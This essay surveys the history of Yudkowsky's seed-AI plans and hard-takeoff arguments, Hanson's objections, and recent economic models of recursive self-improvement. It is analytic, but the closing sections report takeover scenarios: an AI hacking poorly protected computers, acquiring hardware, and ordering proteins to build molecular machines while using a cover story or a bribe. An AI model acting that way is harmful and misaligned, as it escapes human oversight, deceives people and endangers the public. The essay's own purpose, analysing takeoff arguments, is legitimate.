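The institute meant to build this system. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed creating an organisation to do so and wrote that he intended to spend his life carrying out the plan. He set a deadline of 2010 but preferred 2005. He expected nanotechnology to become the most likely means of human extinction, and wanted a superhuman AI to arrive before anyone used nanotechnology in a war.

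His first plan relied on a whole industry because he thought a true mind was too complex for any one project with realistic funding. Volunteers would develop the core architecture as open-source software, as they had with Linux. Companies would then adopt it, at first as an intelligent debugger, because it would make ordinary software cheaper to write. Their improvements and computing power would help advance the work. Near the end, the institute would pay for the final development project and run what he called the "Last Program" on rented supercomputers. He expected the institute to begin with one or two full-time developers and grow to a couple of dozen people. He thought a group of that size could probably do the whole job if it had unlimited time.

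By April 2001 Yudkowsky had added a note calling much of the plan obsolete. The institute no longer intended to develop the AI as open source and might not need an industry. Instead, a private team would design a seed AI in three stages. Yudkowsky attributed the change largely to a better understanding of seed AI, which might make it possible to build one with fewer resources. He kept the old plan as a fallback.

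This change matters for the later argument with Hanson about locality. In the first plan, thousands of people and many companies share in the development and the final system draws on all their work, while in the second a small team does it alone. Yudkowsky attributed the change to an advance in theory. He didn't cite any working program that had been easier to build than he expected.

In *Milestones for GISAI* (short for "General Intelligence and Seed AI"), Yudkowsky (2001) described the steps the team would take. Each part of the system would first have to work by itself, and then all the parts would have to work together to produce one "choreographed" thought. The programmers would choose this thought in advance and adjust the system until it produced that thought, without writing code specifically for it.

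After that, the programmers would create a concept such as "three billiard balls" by hand. Later they would delete it and put the AI in a simulated world where the concept was useful, to see whether the AI could form it for itself. Eventually the AI would form the concept of "number" in the same way, which he expected to be extremely difficult. He guessed that the AI could learn tic-tac-toe at some point in this process. Meanwhile, simple heuristics that improve other heuristics, like those in Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, would run in the background.

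All this belonged to the first of the three stages, whose goal was general intelligence. In the second, the AI would use its general intelligence to redesign itself and translate itself from Flare, the institute's planned programming language, into machine code. In the third, either people would teach it until its skills, especially in design, reached the human level, or it would acquire more hardware. The process would end in the Singularity. Yudkowsky expected this last stage to go faster than the others because teaching is quicker than programming.

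The first milestones are far more specific than the last. They give details such as the number of billiard balls, so somebody could check whether they had been met. By the third stage, the plan consists mostly of hoping that a sufficiently intelligent AI will learn what its teachers tell it.

### Hard takeoff as a planning assumption

In the milestones message, Yudkowsky gave three answers to the question of when a hard takeoff might begin. He wrote that a cautious forecaster should assume that humanlike intelligence would arrive only in the third stage, after a great deal of work, while someone planning for Friendliness should assume that a takeoff could begin in the second stage or even the first. He himself guessed that it would begin after the AI's thinking became humanlike but well before the AI equaled a human.

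The second answer comes from Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a near-book-length proposal for giving an AI good goals that would survive as it redesigned itself. He used a toll bridge to show that people who want to be safe may be guarding against opposite mistakes. Conservative financiers assume that only half the expected number of drivers will pay to cross the bridge, while conservative engineers assume ten times the expected number, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks.

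A conservative forecast about AI therefore assumes that self-improvement is slow and needs human help, that the AI takes months or years to surpass people, that it depends on the human economy, and that somebody can switch it off if the first version goes wrong. A conservative safety plan instead assumes a hard takeoff in weeks or hours, an AI with its own nanotechnology, and no chance to recover from a serious error in the first version. A design that is safe under those conditions should also be safe for an AI that only runs a city's traffic lights, but a design that works for traffic lights may fail in the harder case.

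Yudkowsky also argued that a traffic AI has power over the lives of a few million people, while an AI with advanced nanotechnology has power over billions. On a strict count of lives, he wrote, a 0.1% chance of the nanotechnology AI should weigh as much as the certainty of the traffic AI. He didn't consider himself bound by that arithmetic, but thought it showed that a planner should consider how bad an outcome is as well as how likely it is.

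The planning argument gives no reason to expect a hard takeoff, but Yudkowsky did expect one. In the next section of the same document, he called an "ultrarapid takeoff" the most likely scenario. His default scenario was a single seed AI that would become superintelligent and develop nanotechnology as fast as physical processes allowed. The planning argument and the forecast are easy to confuse, especially since Yudkowsky made both. Someone who thinks a takeoff will take twenty years can still accept the planning argument if the chance of a fast one isn't negligible and preparing for it doesn't take too many resources.

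The bridge comparison is weakest on how much overdesign would require. Yudkowsky recommended overdesign "especially when it costs very little", and warned that a planner can make assumptions so conservative that the problem becomes impossible. He wasn't sure that any programming or training would survive the rise of a sufficiently stupid AI. His hard cases include an AI so powerful that no one can oppose it, and many different AIs of which a single unfriendly one could do severe damage. These don't describe one consistent future, but they make sense as a set of loads to test a design against. However, engineers know what a truck weighs and can calculate or measure what a bridge will bear, while nobody could work out the equivalent figures for an AI that didn't exist.

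The two documents also use "hard takeoff" differently. In *Creating Friendly AI*, a hard takeoff takes weeks or hours. In the milestones message, seven weeks later, it means that the AI improves itself without significant human input and doesn't stop until it is well past human intelligence, however long that takes. Yudkowsky wanted the team to finish its work on Friendliness before a hard takeoff, or at least to have certain safeguards in place, but he couldn't tell when one would happen. He believed he knew how to do many things that ought to be sufficient for a hard takeoff, but he didn't know which of them were necessary, so he couldn't rule out a hard takeoff before the team had done them all.

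### What came of the design

The institute never built the seed AI, and it also gave up on Flare. In 2002 Yudkowsky still planned to start building as soon as the institute had the money, which he hoped the paper would help raise.

The paper appeared in 2007 in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a book edited by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin. The editors wrote that some of the book's papers were almost purely theoretical, and that they had chosen these partly because the ideas seemed likely to lead to technical details in the medium term. In the text, Yudkowsky called his paper "far too short" and regretted compressing other people's life's work into single sentences. He wrote that the real test of the theory would be to try to build a mind. He had sounded much more confident two years earlier, when he announced that the theory of general intelligence had arrived.

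Yudkowsky later told readers of his website to forget the word "Singularity", which had picked up "all sorts of unsavory connotations", but he kept Good's idea of an intelligence explosion and the idea of an AI that rewrites itself. Reference works still described the Singularity Institute's plan to build a seed AI after the institute had dropped it. An undated wiki entry on the Alignment Forum states that no seed AI is known to exist and lists the institute among the organisations trying to build one. In the revision history of LessWrong's *Seed AI*, an editor has flagged the entry for updating because it still describes the institute that way.

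## Why would self-improvement explode instead of levelling off?

Good didn't show that each machine's design ability would rise faster than the difficulty of improving on the machine before it. Yudkowsky tried to fill this gap on 1 and 2 December 2008. His argument started from the history of life on Earth and didn't depend on any particular design for a seed AI.

### Natural selection, brains and science

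Yudkowsky treated every achievement as the end of a long chain of optimization. Natural selection shaped human brains, people used their brains to develop science, science taught them how gravity works, and engineers use that knowledge to design a bridge. He divided the chain into five levels, which have nothing to do with the five levels in his design for a mind:

- The metacognitive level is whatever builds the mind. For people this is natural selection, and for an AI it is at first the programmers.
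- The cognitive level consists of the mind's own algorithms, such as those the brain uses for seeing and remembering.
- Metaknowledge is knowledge about how to find things out, such as the scientific method.
- Knowledge includes facts such as how gravity works.
- The object level is the particular problem, such as the bridge.

Knowledge has always helped people find more knowledge, but brains did not change how natural selection works, and science did not rewire brains. Yudkowsky thought this lack of feedback explained why progress had been fairly orderly. Natural selection worked on brains at a roughly constant rate, and brains improved steadily or with a slight acceleration. Then people with much the same brains worked on science and technology for ten thousand years, and their output grew exponentially or a little faster.

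An AI that redesigns its own algorithms would connect the two ends of the chain, because its object-level problem is the design of its own mind.

How much an AI gains from each round of self-improvement depends on its optimization power and on what is left to improve. Yudkowsky divided the speed of an AI's development into three factors: "optimization slope" (how many good opportunities are within reach), "optimization resources" (such as computing power and the number of things it can try), and "optimization efficiency" (how well it uses those resources). Natural selection has roughly constant resources and efficiency, and it only reaches designs close to existing ones. People can have insights that make a whole range of problems easier, as calculus did in physics. A self-improving AI could raise its own efficiency and perhaps acquire more resources, but it can't control the slope, and the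 remaining improvements may be few or very hard to find.

Yudkowsky expressed the effect of closing the loop as a change from one kind of equation to another:

y = f(t) becomes dy/dt = f(y)

In the first equation, the amount y depends only on how much time has passed. In the second, the rate at which y grows depends on how large y already is. He illustrated this with a bond that pays $10 a year. If the bond costs $100, an owner who spends the interest will have received $300 after thirty years, while one who uses it to buy more bonds at the same rate will have gained about $1,645.

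Yudkowsky warned that solving equations like this could not give a realistic description of a self-improving AI. The bond example shows why a feedback loop matters, but not that it will lead to an explosion. Reinvested interest grows exponentially, and Yudkowsky believed that people had already achieved exponential growth without rewriting their brains. For AI to grow much more dramatically, its returns would have to increase as it improved, or the loop would have to run very fast.

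The historical half of the argument is also weaker than it looks, because the number of people doing research grew even if brains may have stayed the same. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort. Yudkowsky mentioned that farming had supported more people, and in a postscript he partly withdrew the claim about knowledge. He still thought that resources had grown exponentially, because people reinvest them, but he was no longer sure that knowledge had.

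### The soft-takeoff keyhole

Yudkowsky's other comparison was a pile of uranium, in which each neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons. The reaction dies out or grows depending on whether k, the average number of further neutrons that each neutron leads to, is below or above 1, so a tiny difference in k can decide the outcome. He contrasted a k of 0.9994 with a k of 1.0006. At the lower value, a pile that starts with 1,000 neutrons has about 549 after a thousand rounds and two or three after ten thousand. At the higher value, it has about 1,822 and then 403,000.

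But k doesn't determine how long a round takes. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes the first self-sustaining pile, built by Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago in 1942. Its k was 1.0006 and its output doubled every two minutes, so Fermi could watch it and shut it down after 28 minutes. It grew this slowly because it depended on the roughly 0.6% of neutrons that uranium releases after a delay. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to give a k of 1.0006, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

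Yudkowsky concluded from feedback loops like these in 2008 that a self-improving AI "should either flatline or blow up". He thought a soft takeoff would happen only if returns diminished in exactly the right way, a condition he called an "extremely narrow soft-takeoff keyhole".

We can test this with a simple family of equations, dy/dt = y^a, where y is the AI's ability, starting at 1, t is time in arbitrary units, and a determines how strongly the AI's ability affects its rate of improvement. If a is below 1, doubling the AI's ability less than doubles its rate of improvement.

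| Time | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 1.9 | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 |
| 1.99 | 3.98 | 7.32 | 40,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |
| 10 | 36 | 22,026 | – |

With a = 1.5, ability becomes infinite at time 2, so the equation must stop being accurate before then. With a = 1, growth is exponential. With a = 0.5, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before, so returns diminish, but ability never stops growing and reaches 2,601 at time 100. Any value of a between 0 and 1 gives growth that neither levels off nor explodes, so this kind of growth doesn't require a finely tuned exponent.

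Growth is strictly exponential only if a is exactly 1, but values slightly above or below 1 can produce similar growth. At time 10, ability is about 13,800 if a is 0.99 and about 37,600 if a is 1.01. These differ by less than a factor of three, even though ability has grown more than ten thousandfold in both cases. An AI might reach some physical limit before anyone could tell whether a was below, equal to or above 1.

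So Yudkowsky's claim needs more than a feedback loop. Progress truly flatlines only if improvements run out altogether, as they do for an optimizing compiler. But he also used "flatlined" more loosely, for an AI that would need another fifty years just to make the changes it had already identified. In that looser sense, the keyhole depends on human timescales. The progress in the table's middle column could take ten days or ten centuries, and Yudkowsky saw no reason why an AI's progress should happen to fit within a human career.

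This version is more plausible, but it doesn't make the keyhole extremely narrow. An hour and a thousand years differ by a factor of almost nine million. If every power of ten in that range were equally likely, a takeoff would still have more than a one-in-four chance of lasting between one year and a hundred. The starting speed also isn't random, because people working at human speed will do most of the early research. On 3 December, Yudkowsky allowed that programmers might push an AI fairly smoothly up to average human ability if it was bad at modifying itself, though he considered a jump more likely.

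His better argument was that real progress is uneven. Insights, bottlenecks and sudden access to more computers would all change its speed, and feedback would amplify those changes. This is a good reason to doubt any smooth forecast, but an uneven process can still take decades. Cunningham and colleagues describe how AI research might have "growth spurts" when AI speeds up only part of the work. For example, if two processes each use half of the computing power and AI can improve only one, overall efficiency can at most double. Progress then slows until AI or people find a way to improve the other.

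### Evidence from hominid brains

Yudkowsky also cited evidence that minds don't become much harder to improve as they get better, at least up to the human level. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. The human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size. People can make things that are, as he put it, a thousand times as neat as what chimpanzees make, but the human brain doesn't seem to need a thousand times as many genes.

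If brains became exponentially harder to improve, natural selection should have slowed drastically on the way to humans. Yudkowsky saw no sign of this and suspected that returns had been increasing slightly. If blind trial and error could get that far without stalling, he reasoned, an intelligent designer ought to do better.

Yudkowsky added that the returns to computing power depend on how a mind uses it. A chess program that searches through possible moves usually needs exponentially more computing power to rise steadily in the rankings. His colleague Michael Vassar had observed that people seem to rise steadily by studying for proportionally longer. Yudkowsky explained that a player like Garry Kasparov searches for regularities in the game, while Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him, searched through moves. An AI somewhere between the two might need ten thousand times the computing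 power to improve itself ten times as fast, which would still be a considerable gain.

The evolutionary evidence counts against one simple form of diminishing returns, in which each step up in intelligence takes ten times as much work as the previous one. But "linear" and "accelerating" mean little without a scale for intelligence, and Yudkowsky didn't have one. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) uses chess Elo ratings to show how much the choice of scale matters. Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, so the same progress can look linear in Elo and exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Similarly, the step from chimpanzee to human looks modest if we measure brain size and enormous if we measure what each species can build.

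The argument also assumes that natural selection for intelligence stayed equally strong over time. Yudkowsky acknowledged that it may have become stronger in the last few million years, perhaps because people preferred clever mates or because brains mattered more to survival. If so, progress could have kept its pace even as returns diminished. Yudkowsky's 2013 report also covers a possible selection effect. Only a species whose ancestors became intelligent can study how that happened, so the path we observe may have been unusually easy.

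Finally, the record stops at humans, which is where the intelligence explosion is supposed to begin. Yudkowsky answered that it would be strange for the easy improvements to run out at or before the human level when they could as easily run out far above it. He also allowed that designers with insight might face diminishing returns where natural selection had not, which seems a fairly large loophole, since it is much the same as the gap that Good left.

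Hanson objected to a related argument, that human minds have so many visible flaws that a better design should be easy to produce. He replied that a flaw can be easy to see and still hard to fix. In February 2010 he compared minds with cities. New York's layout dates from the time of horses and typewriters, and it plainly doesn't suit modern technology. Yet nobody has a theory for designing a city many times better, because how well a city works depends mostly on getting a great many details right. Hanson thought the same was true of minds. His comparison means that a list of the brain's defects, such as its slow neurons, is poor evidence that anyone will soon find a theory for designing much better minds, though it doesn't prove that no such theory exists.

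### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In 2008 Yudkowsky didn't believe that any mathematics could predict the course of a hard takeoff in numbers. Five years later he still expected no precise answers, but he asked for formal models. He now described the central problem as "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much additional thinking an AI gains when it uses its thinking to obtain larger or faster computers or to write better algorithms. He sketched three possibilities:

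- In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. Good ideas become exponentially harder to find, and even millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only slightly more than one. AI doesn't replace most skilled workers, and life goes on much as before.
- In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1. AI gradually takes over more of the world's mental work, and the whole economy speeds up. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had not confirmed that it was a fair summary.
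- In an "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 and the gains come back quickly. One AI rewrites its software or gets hold of far more hardware, and becomes much more intelligent before it needs to build a single chip factory.

The middle case is close to the soft takeoff that Yudkowsky had argued could happen only under a narrow range of conditions. He still thought it was wrong, but now treated it as a position that needed an answer.

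His argument for the fizzle used logarithms. Suppose that an AI spends w units of work on improving itself and gets back log(w) units, which it adds to the original amount and invests again. If w is 1,000 and the logarithm is natural, the return is about 6.908 the first time, 6.915 the second time, and almost the same every time after that. Improvement levels off here because the 1,000 units are treated as a single investment. If the AI keeps working and its ability grows at a rate equal to the logarithm of that ability, it will improve indefinitely, though slowly. Predicting a fizzle therefore requires assumptions about what the AI reinvests, how often it does so, and how hard the ideas are to find.

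Yudkowsky wanted people on each side to write down their curves for how returns behave, so that others could check whether the same assumptions would also have made human evolution stall or made science explode centuries ago. He quoted the futurist Anders Sandberg's complaint about a "notable lack" of models of how an intelligence explosion could happen.

A few people had written down equations for a speed-up much earlier. Ord describes one from 1985 by Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of machine learning, in which AIs do all the research needed to make computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the AIs then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on, and the speed becomes infinite after four years. The model assumes that every doubling needs the same amount of research and that the AIs get faster but not cleverer.

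### An equation for AI research

The newest models replace Solomonoff's assumption with a term for ideas that get harder to find. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use an equation that economists developed for technological progress in general:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, the speedup is less than double because researchers duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) determines how quickly improvements get harder to find as the software gets better.

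As long as people do the research, E doesn't depend on A. But suppose that AI does all of it. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so E is proportional to A. Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β)

where c is a constant. This is the equation from the table, with a equal to 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if the ratio r = λ/β is greater than 1. The ratio r is known as the returns to research effort.

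Chan and colleagues took their values from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's 2025 analysis of the history of three AI subfields, which found central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. The averages were 1.40 for *λ* and 1.01 for *β*. With a fixed number of human researchers, these figures make *a* almost exactly zero, so software would improve by about the same amount every year. With full automation, *a* rises to 1.39. Each doubling of software quality would then take about 76% as long as the one before, and progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. The full-automation case puts measured values into Yudkowsky's step from y = f(t) to dy/dt = f(y), and the resulting growth is faster than exponential.

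The numbers are very uncertain, though. The 90% intervals for r in the three subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three include values below 1, at which progress would slow down. The average λ is also surprising, since a value above 1 means that doubling the researchers more than doubles their output. According to Ord, the standard theory assumes that λ is at most 1. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, r would be 0.99, just below the threshold. If β were lower too, so that r kept its average value, progress would still accelerate, but each doubling would take about 82% as long as the last.

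Chan and colleagues list several reasons why the true value might differ:

- Computing power grew rapidly during the period that Ho and Whitfill studied. Some of the progress that they credited to software may really have depended on larger computers, in which case r would be lower once computing power stopped growing so fast.
- Most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, which would make r higher.
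- More capable AI may be worth more than a larger number of AIs, since no number of mediocre researchers may be able to replace one genius. This would also favour an explosion.
- Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the authors of published papers, which could bias the result in either direction.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that returns to software research may be high enough for growth to accelerate, but that estimates from ordinary software are inconclusive. It also cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 20% chance of explosive growth two years after the arrival of high-level machine intelligence.

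The equation also leaves out some likely obstacles. It assumes that more efficient software means more research, whereas *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models a case where some research tasks still need a human. In that model, the growth of research capacity depends on the smaller of two gains, one from making AI more efficient and the other from making it able to do more of the tasks that only people could do before. Running more copies of an AI achieves little if they all have to wait for the same person. They may also have to wait for computers to test their ideas on, and *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that whether they do depends heavily on how large the experiments need to be.

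### Is the loop strong enough now?

Chan and colleagues calculated what would happen after full automation, whereas Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how strong the loop is today. They measured AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Algorithmic efficiency, which rises as training an AI to a given level takes less computing power, has been roughly tripling each year, and so has research effort. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index. For progress to accelerate without any more people or computers, each point must raise research productivity by at least 15%.

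They used engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work to estimate that the real figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. On these numbers, a threefold gain in efficiency makes research slightly less than twice as productive. Research would have to become three times as productive for AI progress to accelerate by itself, so they concluded that this isn't happening yet, although the loop seems to be getting stronger.

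The gap between 9% and 15% is small compared with the uncertainty. In one of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite, algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If that is right and the other figures stay the same, the threshold falls to about 7%, and AI has already passed it. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI coders had grown a hundredfold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold. AI companies hold most of the data that could reduce this uncertainty, including how they divide their research budgets between people, experiments and AI labour.

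Even if the loop passes the threshold, progress can't accelerate forever. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical and computational limits, though nobody knows how far away those limits are. Ord adds that improvement comes in rounds, because each new system must be designed, trained and tested before it can help with the next. For growth to approach infinity in a finite time, as in the last column of the table, these rounds would have to keep getting shorter without limit. Ord thinks they will more likely reach some minimum length.

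In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord said that recursive self-improvement probably wouldn't set off an intelligence explosion. But his paper describes what one might look like. Progress would speed up while AI took over the research and shortened each round of improvement, then continue at a fast exponential rate, and finally level off, possibly well below the highest intelligence that physics allows.

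## Why did the writers expect hours or weeks instead of years?

A feedback loop can accelerate over decades or within an afternoon, depending on how long each round takes. Anyone who expected a hard takeoff therefore also needed a reason to think the rounds would be short.

The writers gave very different figures, and they weren't always timing the same thing. One of the oldest estimates, in Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), is also one of the longest. He thought it would take about ten years to get from the first machine with human problem-solving ability in several fields to ten thousand copies of it, which would roughly equal the world's creative computer scientists. He expected the fastest growth to begin only then and to take another eleven years. Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if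 it took decades or centuries, according to *Superintelligence 6*, an online summary of the relevant chapter of his book.

| Date | Writer | Time stated | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Solomonoff | "about 11 more years" | From machines that equal all computer scientists to an "infinity point" |
| November 1996 | Yudkowsky | "four years" | From AI researchers of human ability to infinite computing power |
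| June 2001 | Yudkowsky | "very quickly by the standards of human timescales" | From human level to enormously beyond it |
| 1 December 2008 | Yudkowsky | "weeks or hours rather than years or decades" | A fast, local jump in capability |
| 10 December 2008 | Hanson, paraphrasing Yudkowsky | "within roughly a week" | From unimportant to able to take over the world |
| 11 December 2008 | Yudkowsky | "two years" | A slower FOOM that would still support his argument |
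| 2013 | Hanson, paraphrasing the same view | a weekend | From an unnoticed machine in a basement to able to take over the world |
| 2014 | Bostrom | minutes to days | A fast takeoff, from human level to superintelligence |

Hanson's week begins while the AI is still unimportant, so it includes a stretch that Yudkowsky expected to take years.

### Two years, one year, six months

In November 1996 Yudkowsky told the extropians list that computer power "goes to infinity four years after computer researchers reach human equivalence". The researchers he meant were AIs. A longer version went on a web page, "Staring into the Singularity", which Yudkowsky announced in *Sites* (1996), a message to the same list. The Swedish statistician Olle Häggström (2013), in *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate*, quotes the steps:

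1. Computing speed doubles every two years.
2. More exactly, it doubles every two years of work.
3. If AIs do the work, it doubles every two subjective years, meaning two years as the AIs experience them.

The doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, as in Ord's summary of Solomonoff, so the total never exceeds four years.

The full series takes four years, much longer than a hard takeoff, but its last part is fast enough to count as one. After eight doublings, the AIs run 256 times as fast as people, and the infinitely many doublings that remain all happen in less than six days.

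The third step is weak because it treats the whole two years as thinking, which faster AIs would finish sooner, when chips also have to be manufactured. Suppose, using invented numbers, that thinking takes 18 of the 24 months, and that making and installing the chips takes the other six, which the AIs can't shorten. The table shows the resulting series.

| Doubling | Months needed, if all of it is thinking | Total months | Months needed, with six for manufacturing | Total months |
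|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 2nd | 12 | 36 | 15 | 39 |
| 3rd | 6 | 42 | 10.5 | 49.5 |
| 4th | 3 | 45 | 8.25 | 57.75 |
| 10th | 0.05 | 47.95 | 6.04 | 96 |
| 20th | almost 0 | 48 | 6 | 156 |

With the fixed six months, the AIs are eight times as fast after a little over four years. Progress settles at two doublings a year, four times the original pace, rather than accelerating to a singularity.

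On 17 November 1996, a day before Yudkowsky announced the page, Hanson replied that computer power isn't the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument to show that it doubles every two subjective years. Eugene Leitl, another subscriber, rejected Yudkowsky's first step as well. He thought that hardware progress came in jumps, that memory speed was hardly rising, and that chip-makers would reach the limits of their printing process and then have to wait for nanotechnology.

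Yudkowsky himself soon wrote, in a 1998 message titled *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, that he had got "large chunks" of the page wrong. Ten years later, in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he asked how much the pace at Intel would change if its engineers had to use computers from 1998, or if someone gave them sealed computers from 2018. He didn't work at Intel and wasn't sure, but he thought that predicting a fall to the 1998 pace, or a tenfold rise, would be far off. Hanson noted that Jed Harris, a chip expert, seemed to disagree. Either way, an engineer with a better computer still thinks at human speed, so the example doesn't tell us much about AI engineers.

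Häggström used to explain the intelligence explosion with this series but later decided that was a mistake. He wrote that an intelligent listener can easily find good objections to the series, and may then wrongly conclude that they refute the whole idea of an intelligence explosion.

Solomonoff's original model was more careful than the four-year version in Ord's summary. In the original, the cost of computing halves every four years while people do the research. Machines then join the human research community at a rate that depends on how much people spend on them. If a year's spending would buy machines equal to the whole community at the starting price, computing power becomes infinite after 4.6 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11.1 years, and with a hundredth, 21.5. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations stop working, and predicted only that the machines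 would grow at least a hundredfold in the eleven years. He still thought that getting a century's worth of inventions in a single year would shock people.

Chalmers calls a repeated increase in machines' speed a "speed explosion" and treats it as logically independent of an intelligence explosion, though he thinks the two work well together. In his example, each generation of machines takes two subjective years to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. After ten generations, which would take just under four years, the machines would be 1,024 times as fast and about 2.6 times as intelligent. He adds that the laws of physics would stop the series at some point.

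### Fast chips and slow neurons

Yudkowsky's later arguments depended less on chips getting faster, because he thought they were already fast enough. An ordinary processor in 2008 ran at 2 GHz, or two billion steps a second, while he said a neuron fires a hundred times a second "on a good day". At those rates, the processor completes as many steps in three minutes as a neuron does in a century.

On 11 December 2008 he used the same comparison to argue about timescales. He counted the steps that a 2 GHz processor can take one after another in a given time, and his figures are right to the nearest power of ten:

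| Period | Seconds | Steps at 2 GHz | Yudkowsky's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 604,800 | 1.2 × 10^15 | 10^15 |
| Two years | 6.3 × 10^7 | 1.3 × 10^17 | 10^17 |
| A century | 3.2 × 10^9 | 6.3 × 10^18 | 10^19 |

He called everything between a week and a century "a narrow window", so a takeoff, if it happened at all, would probably have a natural maximum speed that people would consider fast.

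But the table doesn't show how many steps a takeoff needs. If it needs 10^19, it would take more than a century on one such processor. Yudkowsky had also pointed out that a week, which sounds short to a human, is 10^49 Planck intervals (a unit of time from fundamental physics). Hanson said this made him feel like the woman in the Monty Python sketch who agrees to give up her liver after hearing how vast the universe is.

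A thought also takes many processor steps. One step might add two numbers, while a brain has about a hundred trillion synapses working at once. If each synapse handles a hundred signals a second, the brain handles 10^16 signals a second. On this crude count, keeping up with one person would take five million 2 GHz processors, and an AI that needed all of them would think at human speed.

Yudkowsky suspected that most of the brain's parallel activity consists of looking up stored results, because neurons are too slow to compute them again. If so, a well-designed AI could skip most of this activity, and a medium-sized cluster of computers might think much faster than a person. He also suspected that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps from 1996, could run a mind roughly as formidable as a human one, but he called this a "very rough eyeball estimate, no real numbers behind it".

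The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers also finds the comparison frightening. In *What about the Singularity?*, he writes that electronics are six to eight orders of magnitude faster than the brain. He imagines that his laboratory builds a human-level AI around noon one Friday and everybody goes off to celebrate without shutting down the computers. If they come back at nine on Monday morning, 69 hours have passed. That is nearly 7,900 years for an AI that thinks a million times as fast as a person, and about 790,000 years at the top of Kuipers's range.

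The story assumes that the first human-level AI will run at full electronic speed, but its builders might well need all their computers to make it think at all.

### Sudden gains

Even a very fast mind would have to wait for a factory if it needed new chips, but Yudkowsky thought it could start with existing computers. It could break into badly protected machines, or rent a huge number of computers and use half of their capacity to earn the rent. He wrote that hominid brains grew about fivefold in five million years, while a successful AI might expand onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

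His own illustrative numbers give a more modest result. If ten thousand times as much hardware makes self-improvement only ten times as fast, his AI with fifty years of planned changes would still need five years. He also argued that every later improvement to the AI's code would run on ten thousand times as much hardware and so lead to more improvements than before. The extra computers would therefore help to start a hard takeoff, but most of the speedup would still have to come from this feedback.

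Chess suggests that a sudden increase in hardware may improve AI less than one might expect. A blog post from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, shows that the ratings of chess programs rose in almost a straight line for more than thirty years, although computing power and algorithms both improved exponentially. A program rated 100 points above another can expect to beat it 64% of the time. If AI research worked the same way, a thousandfold increase in hardware would add only a fixed number of points. But Ord's discussion of these ratings shows that the line is straight partly because of how the rating scale works.

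Whether there is an overhang depends on whether people lacked hardware or theory before they built the AI. Vinge thought it was probably foolish to expect human-level AI before computers matched the brain's power. He considered it far-fetched that somebody might build one on weaker hardware by letting it run slowly. If he was right, the first such AI may need one of the largest computers of its day, leaving it little room to expand. Yudkowsky believed that hardware had run far ahead of AI theory. In that case, an AI built on a new theory would have plenty of computing power available. He thought it possible, but less likely, that an AI would already use enormous amounts of hardware or make poor use of more, and so could not FOOM just by getting a hundred times as much.

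Yudkowsky also expected sudden gains that didn't come from extra computers. In September 1998 he wrote that a seed AI would develop in "sharp snaps and bottlenecks", with slow progress only when people helped or added computing power. By 2008 he expected one such jump when an AI could do AI theory well enough to rewrite the standard textbook. He found some support in prehistory, where tools suddenly became far more sophisticated when the Cro-Magnons arrived, even though human and chimpanzee brains have much the same overall anatomy. He said this suggested, but only lightly, that a few final changes may have made the whole design work much better.

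Even if Yudkowsky was right about the jumps, they may not be quick. The Cro-Magnons' arrival was sudden only by the standards of evolution, where a few thousand years is a short time. In 1998 he wrote that a seed AI might be slow enough for people to watch the snap "in slow motion".

### Proteins by mail

Yudkowsky's 2008 definition of FOOM included full-scale nanotechnology, and no AI could build conventional factories for that in a few weeks. He suggested that the AI could instead order custom proteins over the internet, "with seventy-two-hour turnaround time", and use them to build its first molecular machines. Most laboratories already outsourced such work, and he didn't think one more order would alarm anybody. If it did, he thought the AI could invent a cover story or pay a bribe.

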